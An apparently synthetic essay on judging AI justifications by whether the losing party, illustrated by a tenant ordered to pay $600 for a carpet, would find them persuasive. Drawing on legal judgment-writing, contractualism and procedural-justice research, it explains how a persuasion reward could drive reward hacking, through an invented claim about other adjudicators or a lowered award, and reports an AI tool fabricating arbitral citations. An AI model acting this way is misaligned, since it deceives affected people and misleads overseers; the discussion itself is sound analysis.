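# Persuasiveness to the losing party as a criterion for evaluating AI reasoning

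## The criterion and its origin in legal judgment writing

Persuasiveness to the losing party is a criterion for evaluating the reasons an AI system gives when it decides, or advises, against someone's interest. A justification is good to the extent that the losing party would find it persuasive. The verdict is the decision alone, the justification is the reasoning given to the reader in support of it, and the losing party is whoever the verdict goes against, such as a tenant who has to pay or an applicant who doesn't get the loan.

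Persuasiveness to the losing party competes with two more familiar standards, correctness and faithfulness. A verdict is correct if it is right by the facts and rules that govern the case, and its justification is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that actually produced the decision. An AI system can meet both standards without persuading anyone, or persuade someone while failing both. Asking the losing party is attractive because they often know the facts at first hand and have a strong motive to look for mistakes. It is much less clear whether that makes their reaction worth measuring or training a model on. No published study appears to train a model on exactly this criterion, so most of the evidence comes from related settings, the oldest of which is the court.

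### The carpet case

Suppose a tenant moves out of a rented flat and leaves the carpet ruined. The landlord claims $900, which is what the carpet cost. A carpet of that kind should last nine years, and this one was three years old. An AI adjudicator (a system that reads both sides' statements and issues a decision) orders the tenant to pay $600. The calculation spreads the price evenly over the carpet's life, so that the carpet loses $100 of value a year:

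$900 × (9 − 3) / 9 = $600

The tenant is the losing party here, though the landlord also ends up $300 short of the claim.

The landlord mostly wants the money and some acknowledgement of being in the right. A justification that would do for the landlord is very short:

> The tenant ruined the carpet and has to answer for it. The tenant must pay $600.

A neutral reader, say an auditor who checks a sample of the adjudicator's decisions, needs the rule and the figures:

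> A tenant who destroys an item owes what it was worth at the time, which is less than the price of a new one. The carpet cost $900 and had six of its nine years left, so it was worth six ninths of $900, or $600.

Now suppose the tenant had argued that the carpet was already worn, and that nobody should have to buy their landlord a new one. A justification addressed to the tenant would start there:

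> You argued that the carpet was already worn and that you should not have to buy your landlord a new one. You are right, so you do not owe the full $900. The first three years of wear are the landlord's cost, which takes $300 off. But the damage ruined a carpet that had six more years of use in it, and the $600 pays for those years. If a receipt or photograph shows that the carpet was older than three years, you would owe less.

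The verdict is the same in every version, and nothing in any of them is false. The last one adds the tenant's own argument, an admission that part of it succeeded, the point where it fails, and the evidence that would change the result. The tenant may still be unpersuaded. They may reasonably object that nine years is too long a life to assume for a cheap carpet, or they may just not have $600, which is a real problem but not a flaw in the reasoning. The adjudicator could also add that most adjudicators would have charged the full $900, so the tenant has got off lightly. This might persuade the tenant better than any of the other versions, but it would be made up, and the tenant couldn't easily find that out.

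### The maxim

English lawyers have a saying that "a judgment is written for the losing party" (*A short judgment must be a careful judgment*, Practical Law Dispute Resolution Blog, 2019). On this view, the winner only cares about having won.

Sir Robert Megarry, then head of the Chancery Division of the English High Court, made this point himself in a 1977 address to Canadian lawyers. He recalls in *Temptations of the Bench* that he used to ask students who was the most important person in a courtroom. Many said the judge, but his answer was "the litigant who is going to lose". He wanted a reasonable loser to leave feeling that the hearing had been full and fair. He excluded unreasonable litigants, whom nothing would satisfy "even if they win".

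Megarry's example is a case from some twenty years earlier, in which he represented a businessman who believed he had exercised an option to renew his lease. The landlord raised three defences: the agent who received the tenant's letter had no authority to accept it, the letter arrived late, and the letter didn't exercise the option. The third was plainly right and would have decided the case in minutes. The judge heard all three anyway, which took an hour or two, and found for the tenant on the agent and the timing before finding against him on the wording. The tenant lost, but he had seen the judge reject the two arguments that had most annoyed him. Megarry described him afterwards as "defused".

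The story is rather weak evidence, because it concerns one client, as his own barrister remembered him, and he may have been calmed without being convinced. Researchers have since studied more systematically why losers accept rulings. Megarry was also talking about how to hear a case, and only by extension about how to write the judgment. Robin Jacob, another English judge, applied the idea directly to writing. In an article excerpted in barnoldlaw's *Judgments* (2020), Jacob recalled asking a member of the Canadian Supreme Court why his judgments were so long, often with more than a hundred case citations. The Canadian judge replied that he was writing for the parties, the profession and the academics. Jacob disagreed, saying that the parties came first, in particular the "guy who loses".

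Not every senior judge would agree with Jacob. Lord Burrows of the UK Supreme Court thought a judgment could have a very wide audience, including other judges, students and the public, and that higher courts should give more weight to readers outside the case. In *Judgment-Writing* (2021), he also wrote that a good judgment must be correct on the facts and the law, and that style is secondary. The disagreement about audience mostly disappears for a carpet dispute, which sets no precedent and which hardly anyone but the parties will read about.

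American court judges received similar guidance, but it asked them to persuade the public and only to explain the result to the losing party. In the foreword to the Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Writing Manual* (1991), the Center's director, William Schwarzer, wrote that it is not enough for a decision to be correct. An opinion also has "to explain and to persuade", and he meant it to persuade the world in general. The manual says that the parties already know the facts and need only as much law as gives the losing party "a clear explanation for the result". It also warns that opinions should not turn into briefs or "become a vehicle for advocacy".

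### The duty to give reasons

English courts turned part of this advice into a legal duty, though the duty is narrower than the maxim. In *Meek v City of Birmingham District Council* (Bingham, 1987), the council had dismissed a driver, Alan Meek, for taking building materials and misusing a vehicle. An industrial tribunal found the dismissal unfair, but its written decision left out what the council believed Meek had taken, what questions it had put to him, and what further investigation it ought to have made. The council therefore could not tell what it should have done differently. Bingham held that parties have a right to know "why they have won or lost", so the right covers winners too. The Court of Appeal upheld an order for a rehearing, and Meek had to start again even though he had won.

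The leading authority is *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick*, decided in 2002. *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* (Hill, 2026) reproduces it at length. The court started from an earlier appeal, *Flannery*, in which a 29-page trial judgment had failed because the judge preferred one side's experts without explaining why. The appeal court gave two grounds for requiring reasons. Without them, the losing party cannot tell whether the court made a mistake, and so whether an appeal is worth bringing. Having to give reasons also "concentrates the mind", which makes a decision more likely to rest on the evidence.

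The requirement in *English* is modest. A court judge need not answer every argument, and a losing party should not appeal for lack of reasons unless they still cannot understand the result despite knowing the evidence and both sides' submissions. Because the test is whether the party can understand the decision, the duty is met for a tenant who follows every step from $900 to $600, even if they think the outcome outrageous.

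A judge can reach a decision that survives an appeal without adequately explaining it to the losing party, as a 2025 case shows. A deputy court judge had barred Xinbo, a Chinese partnership, from defending a claim unless it arranged the return of some disputed shares and paid €10 million into court. He said he chose the sum because "it strikes me as a round figure". Falk (2025), in *GLAS SAS (London Branch) v European Topsoho SARL & Ors*, found that he had engaged very little with Xinbo's case beyond remarks about "surreality" and "scepticism", and held his reasoning inadequate. She then considered Xinbo's arguments herself, explained why each one failed, and left the order unchanged.

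Falk also advised court judges, as a rule of thumb, to concentrate more on why the losing party's case fails than on the attractions of the winner's. She thought this was fair and likely to reduce appeals, and said that it also "helps to ensure rigour". McLachlin (2010), then Canada's chief justice, likewise insisted in *Remarks of the Rt. Hon. Beverley McLachlin, P.C.* on dealing frankly with all of the loser's arguments, and called this perhaps the best check against a wrong conclusion. The Australian court judge Sir Frank Kitto, whose 1973 paper is the subject of Gageler's *Why write judgments*, accepted that the parties want to know how the court reached its result, but he thought the greatest advantage of writing was that the writer has to think harder to get the words down.

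If that is right, addressing the loser improves the verdict as well as the explanation, provided the writer is still willing to change the verdict. The evidence is testimony from people describing their own work. The American appeals judge Patricia Wald described colleagues who switched their result halfway through a draft because it "just won't write". But in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric*, Wald regarded hurried writing in support of a preordained result as a different activity that invites no self-doubt. About three quarters of federal appeals decided on the merits in the year to September 1994 ended in unpublished opinions, and Wald thought the message to the loser in many of these was "You never had a real chance". An AI system that fixes on $600 and then composes its reasons is in the same position as Wald's hurried colleagues, even if its letter to the tenant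 is courteous.

Richard Posner, after thirty years on a US appeals court, wrote in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013) that judges like to say they merely apply the law, partly "to deflect criticism and hostility on the part of losing parties". He objected to this pose, not to written reasons. He thought most appeals do come down to applying known law, and he wanted decisions to make sense to lay people and persuade them. His remark still complicates the maxim, because a loser may calm down after reading a misleading account of how the court reached its decision. Posner also believed that in a substantial share of argued civil appeals, a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side. In those cases, a loser who finds the opinion convincing has learned little about whether the opposite result would have been wrong.

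### AI systems that decide or draft decisions

The question has become practical because AI systems now help produce binding decisions. The clearest examples are in arbitration, a private alternative to court in which the parties submit their dispute to a neutral arbitrator, who issues an award. Arbitrators increasingly use AI in reaching their decisions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the Canadian case that brought the practice to wider attention.

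The arbitration in that case concerned a claim of about CAD 1.2 million by a clinic against a public healthcare institution in Quebec. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the tribunal dismissed the claim as out of time. In November 2025 the claimants applied to annul the award, arguing that an AI tool had made up its legal sources. The Quebec Superior Court agreed and set the award aside on April 22, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, and notes that every legal citation in the award was fictitious. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court found the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The court did not rule out lighter use of AI. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), it also stressed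 that written reasons contribute to transparency and trust in the judicial process.

The losing side challenged the citations, which supports the idea that losers are motivated to check. But a loser who took the citations on trust could easily have found the award persuasive, since it appeared to be supported by law. Invented cases are also unusually easy to catch. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone would detect overreliance on AI when the citations are genuine.

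Quebec's courts have since set strict limits on how their own judges may use generative AI, after a newspaper reported that a court judge's decision also contained fake case law. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) summarises the guidelines. Court judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. The ban on drafting reasons makes sense if Kitto was right that judges do a good deal of their deciding while they write.

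### Advice, test and reward

People can use the losing-party criterion in three ways, and an argument for one use doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

Jacob and Falk used the criterion as advice to write with the losing party in mind. A developer could do the same by instructing an AI adjudicator to address the tenant's arguments and say which of them succeeded. Nobody measures the tenant's reaction in this use, and if the advice works badly, the result is a poor letter.

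Used as a test, the criterion applies to a finished justification. Someone shows the text to the tenant, to people playing the tenant, or to another AI model told to read it as the tenant would, and records whether it persuades them. An operator could use the results to compare two adjudicators or to hold back a bad explanation. The test can be wrong, since the invented line about other adjudicators charging $900 might well pass, but it doesn't by itself make the adjudicator more likely to invent things.

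Using the criterion as a reward in training changes the adjudicator. Developers shape language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or another model gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This cycle repeats over a great many cases. Under the losing-party criterion, the scorer would be the tenant or, more cheaply, a model imitating a tenant, and the reward might be 1 when the justification persuades and 0 when it doesn't.

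Suppose, with made-up figures, that the honest explanation of the $600 persuades 40 tenants in 100, and that adding the false line about other adjudicators raises the number to 60. The average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the false line, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the line is true. If the model also controls the verdict, it can raise the reward even more easily by ordering the tenant to pay $300. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without doing the task better. A developer can prevent the lower award by fixing the amount at $600 and rewarding only the wording. The false line would still raise the reward, unless the judge could check it or had help from a party with a reason to expose it, such as a second AI system arguing the other side.

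## What it means to persuade the losing party: assent, compliance and reasonable acceptability

A false statement about other adjudicators might lead more tenants to agree with the $600 order. Whether the adjudicator has then done badly under the losing-party criterion depends on what counts as persuading someone, and there are at least four possible answers.

Persuasion in the most literal sense is assent, which means that the losing party comes to believe the verdict is right. Compliance is weaker and means only that they stop contesting it. A tenant who thinks the order is nonsense may still pay, because an appeal would cost more than $600 or because they are moving abroad next week. A justification is reasonably acceptable if an idealised version of the tenant, who knows the relevant facts and is willing to be fair, would have no good ground to reject it. Answerability means that the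 justification withstands the objections the losing party could raise, so it is closer to surviving cross-examination than to winning someone over.

A justification can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose the adjudicator falsely claims that most of its colleagues would have charged $900, and the tenant is relieved and pays. The adjudicator has won both assent and compliance. But a tenant who knew the claim was false would have good reason to reject the justification (though not necessarily the $600), and the adjudicator couldn't support the claim if someone asked to see the other decisions. Suppose instead that the adjudicator sends the honest letter, conceding the three years of wear, and the tenant appeals anyway out of dislike for the landlord. The adjudicator has won neither assent nor compliance, but the justification may still be reasonably acceptable and answerable.

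Reasonable acceptability and answerability are harder to tell apart. Suppose the landlord forged the invoice and the carpet really cost $720, so the tenant should owe $480. The tenant asks for proof of the price, the adjudicator points to the invoice, and the tenant has nothing further to say. The adjudicator has answered every objection this tenant could raise, but an informed tenant would reject the justification because it charges $120 too much. The version written for the auditor has the opposite problem. It gives the carpet a life of nine years. If that is right for that grade of carpet, an informed tenant has no good ground to reject the result, but a tenant who asks why it is nine years will find no answer in the text.

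An operator can measure assent by asking the tenant, and compliance by counting appeals, but reasonable acceptability and answerability require someone's judgement. This is a serious disadvantage in a standard for evaluating AI systems, so using either one needs a good argument.

### The contractualist case

The best-developed argument comes from contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on what people can justify to one another. It supports reasonable acceptability much more than assent. The best-known version is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's, from 1998, in which an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*).

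An act can pass this test without anyone actually agreeing to anything. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, somewhat regrets choosing the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it rests on the reasons people have to accept or reject principles, whether or not they recognise those reasons, so a tenant's clicking "I accept" does not settle whether the terms are acceptable.

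Scanlon also applies the test to principles, and judges single acts by those principles. In the carpet case, he would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that a person who ruins something pays for the use that was left in it. He looks at principles because people care about more than how a single act affects them. For example, they want to be able to rely on promises and on their privacy, which is possible only if others generally accept certain limits.

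The political philosopher John Rawls came closer to the judges' maxim in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), which describes justification as "argument addressed to those who disagree with us", or to ourselves when we are undecided. Justification has to start from something both sides hold in common, so, he wrote, "mere proof is not justification". A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain premises. It becomes a justification when the other person accepts the premises, or finds the conclusion compelling enough to accept the premises because of it. The adjudicator's sum is a proof in this sense. A tenant who thinks that cheap carpets last five years, and that the bill should therefore be $360, could find no mistake in the arithmetic and still have no justification for the $600.

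Rawls (1997) later added, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, that we must think others could reasonably accept both the premises and the conclusion, not just understand them. His example is Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why the reformer John Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept Calvin's reasons as a free and equal citizen. The duty to give reasons in English law requires only that the loser can understand the result, and Calvin could have met a duty of that kind.

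Rawls meant his standard for public arguments by officials, judges and candidates about constitutional questions and basic justice. A dispute over a ruined carpet is far from that, so anyone who applies the standard to an AI adjudicator in such a dispute is extending it.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly thought that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion. Rainer Forst, another German philosopher, argues that people have a basic right to justification, and that the reasons they receive must be reciprocal and general. Roughly, nobody may claim for themselves what they refuse to others, and nobody may leave out the objections of someone the norm affects. Scanlon mentions Forst's requirement as similar to his own, but he doesn't think Habermas's appeal to deliberation is more fundamental than his own appeal to reasons. The choice between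 Habermas's view and Scanlon's would probably affect how an operator designs an adjudicator. Habermas's view gives the operator more reason to let the tenant reply, whereas a model could in principle apply Scanlon's test without contacting anyone.

### Which objections count

A tenant can object to the $600 in many ways, but contractualists count only some of these objections. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) summarises Scanlon's restrictions as three conditions: an objection must be personal, individual and generic.

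A personal objection concerns the interests of someone the principle affects. The complaint that the world already makes too many carpets isn't personal, even if it's true, because it doesn't concern the tenant's own interests. An individual objection is one that a single person makes on their own behalf, so the tenant can't add other tenants' grievances to their own. A generic objection is available to anyone in a similar position. "I always hated that carpet" isn't generic. "I don't have $600" isn't either as it stands, but the tenant could restate it as the complaint that people on low incomes can't find a large sum at short notice. That would be a fairly good reason to let such tenants pay in instalments, and a weaker reason to reduce what they owe.

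The restriction to individual objections originally came with a ban on adding objections up across people. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is in great pain, and the station can help only by interrupting a match that a huge number of people are watching. If the viewers' small losses add up, enough viewers would justify leaving the technician in pain. Scanlon avoided this conclusion by comparing the technician's complaint with each viewer's separately.

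Scanlon now considers the total ban a mistake. Suppose a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or five on another. Under the one-at-a-time comparison, each of the five has only the same complaint as the lone stranger, so nobody seems to have grounds to insist on saving the five. But the lone stranger is supposed to consider everyone else's reasons before rejecting a principle, and five people have reasons just as strong. Reasons that one person has to consider add up. For example, a father has more reason to go home early if his wife wants help and his daughter also wants him to hear her music practice. Scanlon therefore lets other people's reasons accumulate against someone's objection. He still doesn't let many people combine their small complaints into one large ground for rejecting a principle, because no single person has that large complaint.

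This matters for an adjudicator that handles thousands of similar cases. Suppose a principle excusing the tenant would raise every other tenant's deposit by $5. Under the original ban, no number of $5 losses could outweigh a $600 loss. Under the revised view, the small losses might count against the tenant's objection, if they are relevant to the decision at all. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of when many small burdens outweigh a large one, or of when a reason is relevant, so a developer programming this part of the theory would have to invent some of it.

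### The argument from respect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the contractualist test to the value of people as beings who can assess reasons. Its argument is about conduct in general. Applied to the tenant, and with the steps needed to reach a written justification, it could go like this:

1. People can assess reasons and act on them, and much of the distinctive value of a human life lies in this capacity.
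2. To respect someone is therefore to treat them according to principles that they could not reasonably reject.
3. Ordering the tenant to pay $600 is a way of treating the tenant, and it goes against their interest whether or not they agree to it.
4. So whoever is responsible for the order must be able to justify it by principles that the tenant could not reasonably reject.
5. The tenant can assess only the reasons they can see, so the decision-maker owes them a statement of those reasons.
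6. A good justification is therefore one that the tenant, if informed and fair, would have no good ground to reject.

The account of respect is the most disputed part. The philosopher Gerald Gaus agreed that we owe people justification, but thought respect means giving each person sufficient reason by their own standards, whatever those are, as long as other people can make sense of them. This is much closer to assent. Scanlon objects that this view would let one hard-hearted person block a duty to help the needy just by thinking they don't deserve help, and he asks what has become of respect for the needy. His own test requires people who want to reject a principle to weigh the reasons others have for wanting it. He accepts that choosing between these two ideas of respect is, in a broad sense, a moral choice, so his argument won't persuade someone who starts from Gaus's idea.

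One can also question whether having a justification means having to state it. Scanlon's theory is about which principles people could reject, and an operator could keep an excellent justification on file while sending the tenant one line. Rawls's view supports stating it, because he wanted the principles of a just society to be public so that people could justify their conduct to everyone else. It would be odd to ground a duty in the tenant's ability to assess reasons without giving the tenant any.

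The argument applies to both parties, so the adjudicator owes the landlord a justification too. The losing party gets more attention because they usually have the strongest objection, and an objection from the winner is less likely to defeat the principle. The argument also doesn't justify winning assent by any means. The false claim about other adjudicators persuades the tenant by misleading the capacity to reason that the adjudicator was supposed to respect.

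### Hard cases

A tenant who believes that all rent is theft will reject any argument that he owes his landlord money. If the test is assent, he can veto every justification, and the adjudicator's good and bad letters score the same. Contractualists don't try to win such people over. Rawls said that political liberalism "does not engage" those who want to impose the whole truth, as they see it, through politics. He also thought that a just society may require compliance from people who would gain nothing, in their own view, from being just, and he remarked that "their nature is their misfortune". Megarry likewise left unreasonable litigants out of his advice to judges.

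The danger is that "unreasonable" becomes a label for anyone who keeps arguing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* notes that some critics of Rawls and Habermas think their ideas of rationality only look politically innocent. An AI adjudicator can reduce this risk by classifying objections, rather than people, as reasonable or unreasonable. The tenant who thinks rent is theft may also have a photograph showing that the carpet was six years old, which would cut the bill to $300 regardless of the tenant's politics.

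A deferential tenant creates the reverse problem. Suppose the adjudicator orders the full $900 and the tenant apologises and pays, because they assume the computer knows best or need a good reference. The tenant has fully assented to a decision they had good reason to reject, since they shouldn't pay for three years of ordinary wear. Under Rawls's requirement, anyone who proposes terms must believe that the other side could reasonably agree to them as an equal, "not as dominated or manipulated", and not because a weaker position leaves them little choice.

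A subtler version of the same problem arises when a persuader argues from beliefs that the listener holds and the persuader doesn't. Rawls called this conjecture and allowed it if the speaker is sincere and openly says that they don't assert the premises themselves. An AI model could write to a devout tenant about what scripture teaches on debts and to a libertarian tenant about property rights, and arrive at the same $600 in both letters. By Rawls's standard, it would have to tell each tenant what it was doing, which might well make the letters less persuasive.

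In the carpet case both parties lose something. The landlord has to spend $900 on a new carpet and recovers only $600 from the tenant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasonable person withdraws an objection on seeing that every alternative would put a greater burden on someone else. That doesn't settle this dispute, because charging the full price would cost the tenant the same $300 it saved the landlord. But the landlord's $300 buys three extra years of carpet, as the new one will last nine years and the old one had six left, while the tenant would get nothing for the money. The landlord may still dislike having to spend it now, but this is a weaker objection than the tenant's, and the adjudicator can explain why in a sentence.

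The case gets harder if the landlord is rich and the tenant is poor. Then $600 means far more to the tenant, and a simple comparison of burdens suggests that they should pay nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar difficulty for Scanlon. Suppose Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If the person facing the greater burden always prevails, Grey has to give up the organ, and most people don't believe that. Scanlon replies that the comparison must include the general effects of living under a principle. If anyone could demand an organ they needed more, nobody could count on keeping theirs, including White, who might have to pass it on. Similarly, if the poorer party never had to pay for damage, landlords would probably ask poor tenants for larger deposits or avoid letting to them. Scanlon concedes that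 these judgements are often less clear than the moral conclusions they are supposed to explain, such as the conclusion that Grey may keep the organ.

Some affected people can't take part in the argument. The next tenant will have to live with whatever floor the landlord can afford, but isn't a party to the dispute. An AI system might also refuse home care to someone with advanced dementia, who can neither assent nor object, and whose failure to appeal shows nothing. Reasonable acceptability works better here because a representative can work out what anybody in that position would have reason to object to, though the outcome then depends on how well the representative does this. The theory also has a limit. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, lists the treatment of animals and of people with limited cognitive abilities among the standard objections to Scanlon's view. Scanlon accepts that the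 morality he describes covers only rational beings. He thinks the suffering of other creatures gives us moral reasons of a different kind, but he has no account of them.

### Does "reasonable" bring correctness in by the back door?

How reasonable acceptability handles these cases seems to depend heavily on what counts as "reasonable". A critic could say that we call the tenant's objection unreasonable only because we already think $600 is right. If so, referring to the losing party adds nothing to the test, and an evaluator might as well ask whether the verdict is correct.

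Scanlon answers a closely related charge, that his theory explains wrongness with an idea that is already moral. He says that "reasonable" just refers to what someone has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of considerations. Calling someone unreasonable for refusing to believe what the evidence plainly supports, for example, isn't a moral criticism. The moral content of his theory comes from its rule about which considerations count. These are the reasons people have because of how a principle would affect their own lives, and similar reasons count equally for everyone. He would require a defender of the carpet principle to explain what is at stake for landlords and tenants that makes a landlord's right to the money worth having, rather than just assert that the right exists.

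This reply mostly works against the charge of circularity, but Scanlon himself points out an exception. Whether a reason is relevant to a decision depends partly on the relationship between the people involved, and he calls this "broadly speaking a moral question". His theory can answer some such questions, but he doesn't claim it can answer all of them.

Correctness matters to this standard because the tenant must be "informed". An informed tenant knows how old the carpet was and whether the invoice was genuine, so a justification with a false premise fails. But the two standards still give different results in some cases. Suppose local law made tenants pay the full replacement price, whatever the age of the item. A verdict of $900 would be correct under that law, and the adjudicator could justify applying it. But a fair-minded tenant could still reject the law itself, and the adjudicator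 might be unable to justify it.

More than one result can also be reasonably acceptable. If a carpet of this kind lasts between eight and nine years, a fair-minded tenant might prefer eight, which makes the bill $562.50, and still have no good reason to reject nine. Rawls expected disagreement like this among citizens, who can accept a law as legitimate without thinking it the most reasonable one available.

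An evaluator cannot tell whether an informed tenant would reject a justification without finding out most of what the tenant would need to know. Reasonable acceptability is therefore a poor substitute for checking the facts. It is more useful once the facts are settled, for judging whether the adjudicator has given the tenant's side its proper weight.

### Two proposals for AI systems

Researchers have begun to turn contractualism into methods for AI. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note that an AI system can't convene everyone affected by each decision. They propose that it should approximate the agreement people would reach, and put more effort into this when a case is unusual and the stakes are high. Negotiation between real people takes the most effort. Simulating a negotiation, or working out what would happen if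 everyone followed a certain rule, takes less, and applying an existing rule takes the least. An adjudicator of this kind would apply the ordinary depreciation rule to most carpets and simulate a negotiation for, say, an antique rug that both parties had agreed to leave in a damp room.

To define the ideal agreement, they suggest multiplying together what each person gains from an arrangement *x*, compared with not cooperating:

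∏ Δu<sub>i</sub>(x)

The system should choose the method with the best expected result on this measure, after subtracting the cost of using the method. But the measure rewards mutual benefit, which isn't the same as reasonable acceptability. Suppose that if the two sides don't settle, a court will order the tenant to pay the landlord $600, and the case will cost each side $200. Suppose also that a dollar is worth the same to both. Going to court would leave the tenant $800 down and the landlord $400 up. If they settle for *x* dollars, the product of their gains is (800 − *x*)(*x* − 400), which is largest when *x* is $600. Now suppose that the landlord has a free lawyer and that going to court would cost the tenant $400. The product becomes (1,000 − *x*)(*x* − 600), and the best settlement rises to $800. The tenant pays $200 more for the same carpet because they are in a weaker position, and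 Scanlon would let them object on that kind of ground.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the target could be principles nobody could reasonably reject, rather than mutual benefit. They think much of their approach would still apply. A developer could also choose a fairer starting point than the threat of court, though the result would then depend heavily on the judgment of what is fair.

The researchers illustrated the idea with an experiment on DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The main test had 240 stories in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening a colleague's protected file without permission. In the 120 easy stories, breaking the rule did more harm and helped only the rule-breaker. In the 120 hard ones, it did little harm and benefited everyone, so the researchers labelled breaking the rule as correct. When told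 to follow rules, the models did well on the easy stories and badly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. When the models could choose between the two methods, their accuracy and the amount of text they produced fell in between.

The high scores are less impressive than they look because the prompt for simulating a negotiation told the models to maximise mutual benefit, which the researchers had also used to decide which answers were correct. The experiment shows that models can follow this kind of instruction and save effort by choosing when to use it, but not that the colleague with the protected file would have found the decision acceptable.

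Marcos-Vidal and colleagues stay closer to Scanlon. They represent each objection as a formal argument in ASPIC+, an existing system for deciding which conflicting arguments to accept. Each argument gives one person's moral reason for or against an action, with a number for how strongly the action affects one of that person's values. They discard reasons below a threshold, and when two arguments conflict, the one with the higher number defeats the other.

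Their example is a household AI agent that knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. Another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, is now talking to the agent, and it has to decide whether to tell. The researchers consider two values and assign these weights:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The threshold is 2, which excludes the partner's privacy. The system also takes as given that the information belongs to the smoker, that the partner would receive it, and that the smoker hasn't consented. Under one rule, a person has a privacy concern if information that belongs to them would go to someone else. Under another, a privacy concern about sensitive information counts against disclosure unless the owner consents. These rules give the smoker an argument for silence with a weight of 3. Under a further rule, receiving information can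 support a person's autonomy by letting them make better-informed choices, which gives the partner an argument for disclosure with a weight of 2. The smoker's autonomy passes the threshold but produces no argument, because the smoker wouldn't be receiving anything. The argument for silence outweighs the argument for disclosure, so the agent keeps the secret.

The partner is the losing party here, and their obvious question is why privacy gets a 3. If they had rated their own interest at 3, the arguments would have defeated each other and the system would have reached no verdict. At 4, the agent would have told them about the cigarette. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recognise that people could manipulate the result this way, but they expect that designers would usually set the weights or infer them from context. Problems remain if the weights reflect what people say they care about. A fanatic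 who rates everything at the maximum can't lose, and a deferential person's objections may fall below the threshold before the comparison starts. The framework also ignores the number of reasons on each side, a position Scanlon has since abandoned.

The researchers acknowledge further limits. The system gives a single verdict, the partner cannot reply, it uses only the values that someone has supplied, and the link between a higher number and a reasonable ground for rejection is still informal. They have worked through the cigarette example on paper but have not tried the framework with people. Levine and colleagues scored yes-or-no answers against their own labels. Neither group showed a justification to someone who had lost, or checked whether a model can tell a reasonable objection from an unreasonable one when the two sides disagree about whether it is reasonable.

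## What makes losing parties accept a decision

Psychologists have studied people on the losing side of decisions since the 1970s, mainly in courts, workplaces and encounters with the police. They have mainly found that people accept a bad result more readily when they think the authority reached it fairly and treated them decently. If this also holds for AI adjudicators, a tenant's acceptance of the $600 order may depend as much on how they are treated in the letter as on the quality of its argument.

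### Control, voice and respect

The research began with John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, whose book *Procedural Justice* came out in 1975. They distinguished two kinds of control a party to a dispute can have. Decision control is power over the result, which the parties keep in mediation because a mediator can't impose a settlement. Process control is power over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. People who go to court give up decision control, and Thibaut and Walker thought litigants would mind this less if they kept process control.

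In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, students played rival companies in a business game, and a mock court tried one side for spying on the other. In some trials each side had its own lawyer, while in others a single lawyer presented the evidence for both. The students were more satisfied when they had their own lawyer, whether the court ruled for or against them. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want control over the process because they expect it to lead to a just result.

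The American psychologists E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people also read an authority's behaviour as a sign of their own standing in the group. A judge who listens politely to a tenant shows that the tenant counts as a full member of the community, while a judge who cuts the tenant off shows the opposite. On this view, losing parties care about respect and a chance to speak even when neither could affect the outcome.

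Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by giving students a task and a target to meet. Some students could comment on the target before the experimenter set it, some could comment only after hearing that it was final, and some couldn't comment at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, so a chance of influencing the decision mattered. But those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. An operator could therefore probably improve tenants' opinion of an AI adjudicator by adding a comment box, even if nobody read the comments.

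Tyler also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, interviewing 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or the courts, views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether the treatment had seemed fair than on whether the result had been favourable. Such interviews can exaggerate the importance of fair treatment, because someone who is angry about losing may remember the judge as ruder than they were.

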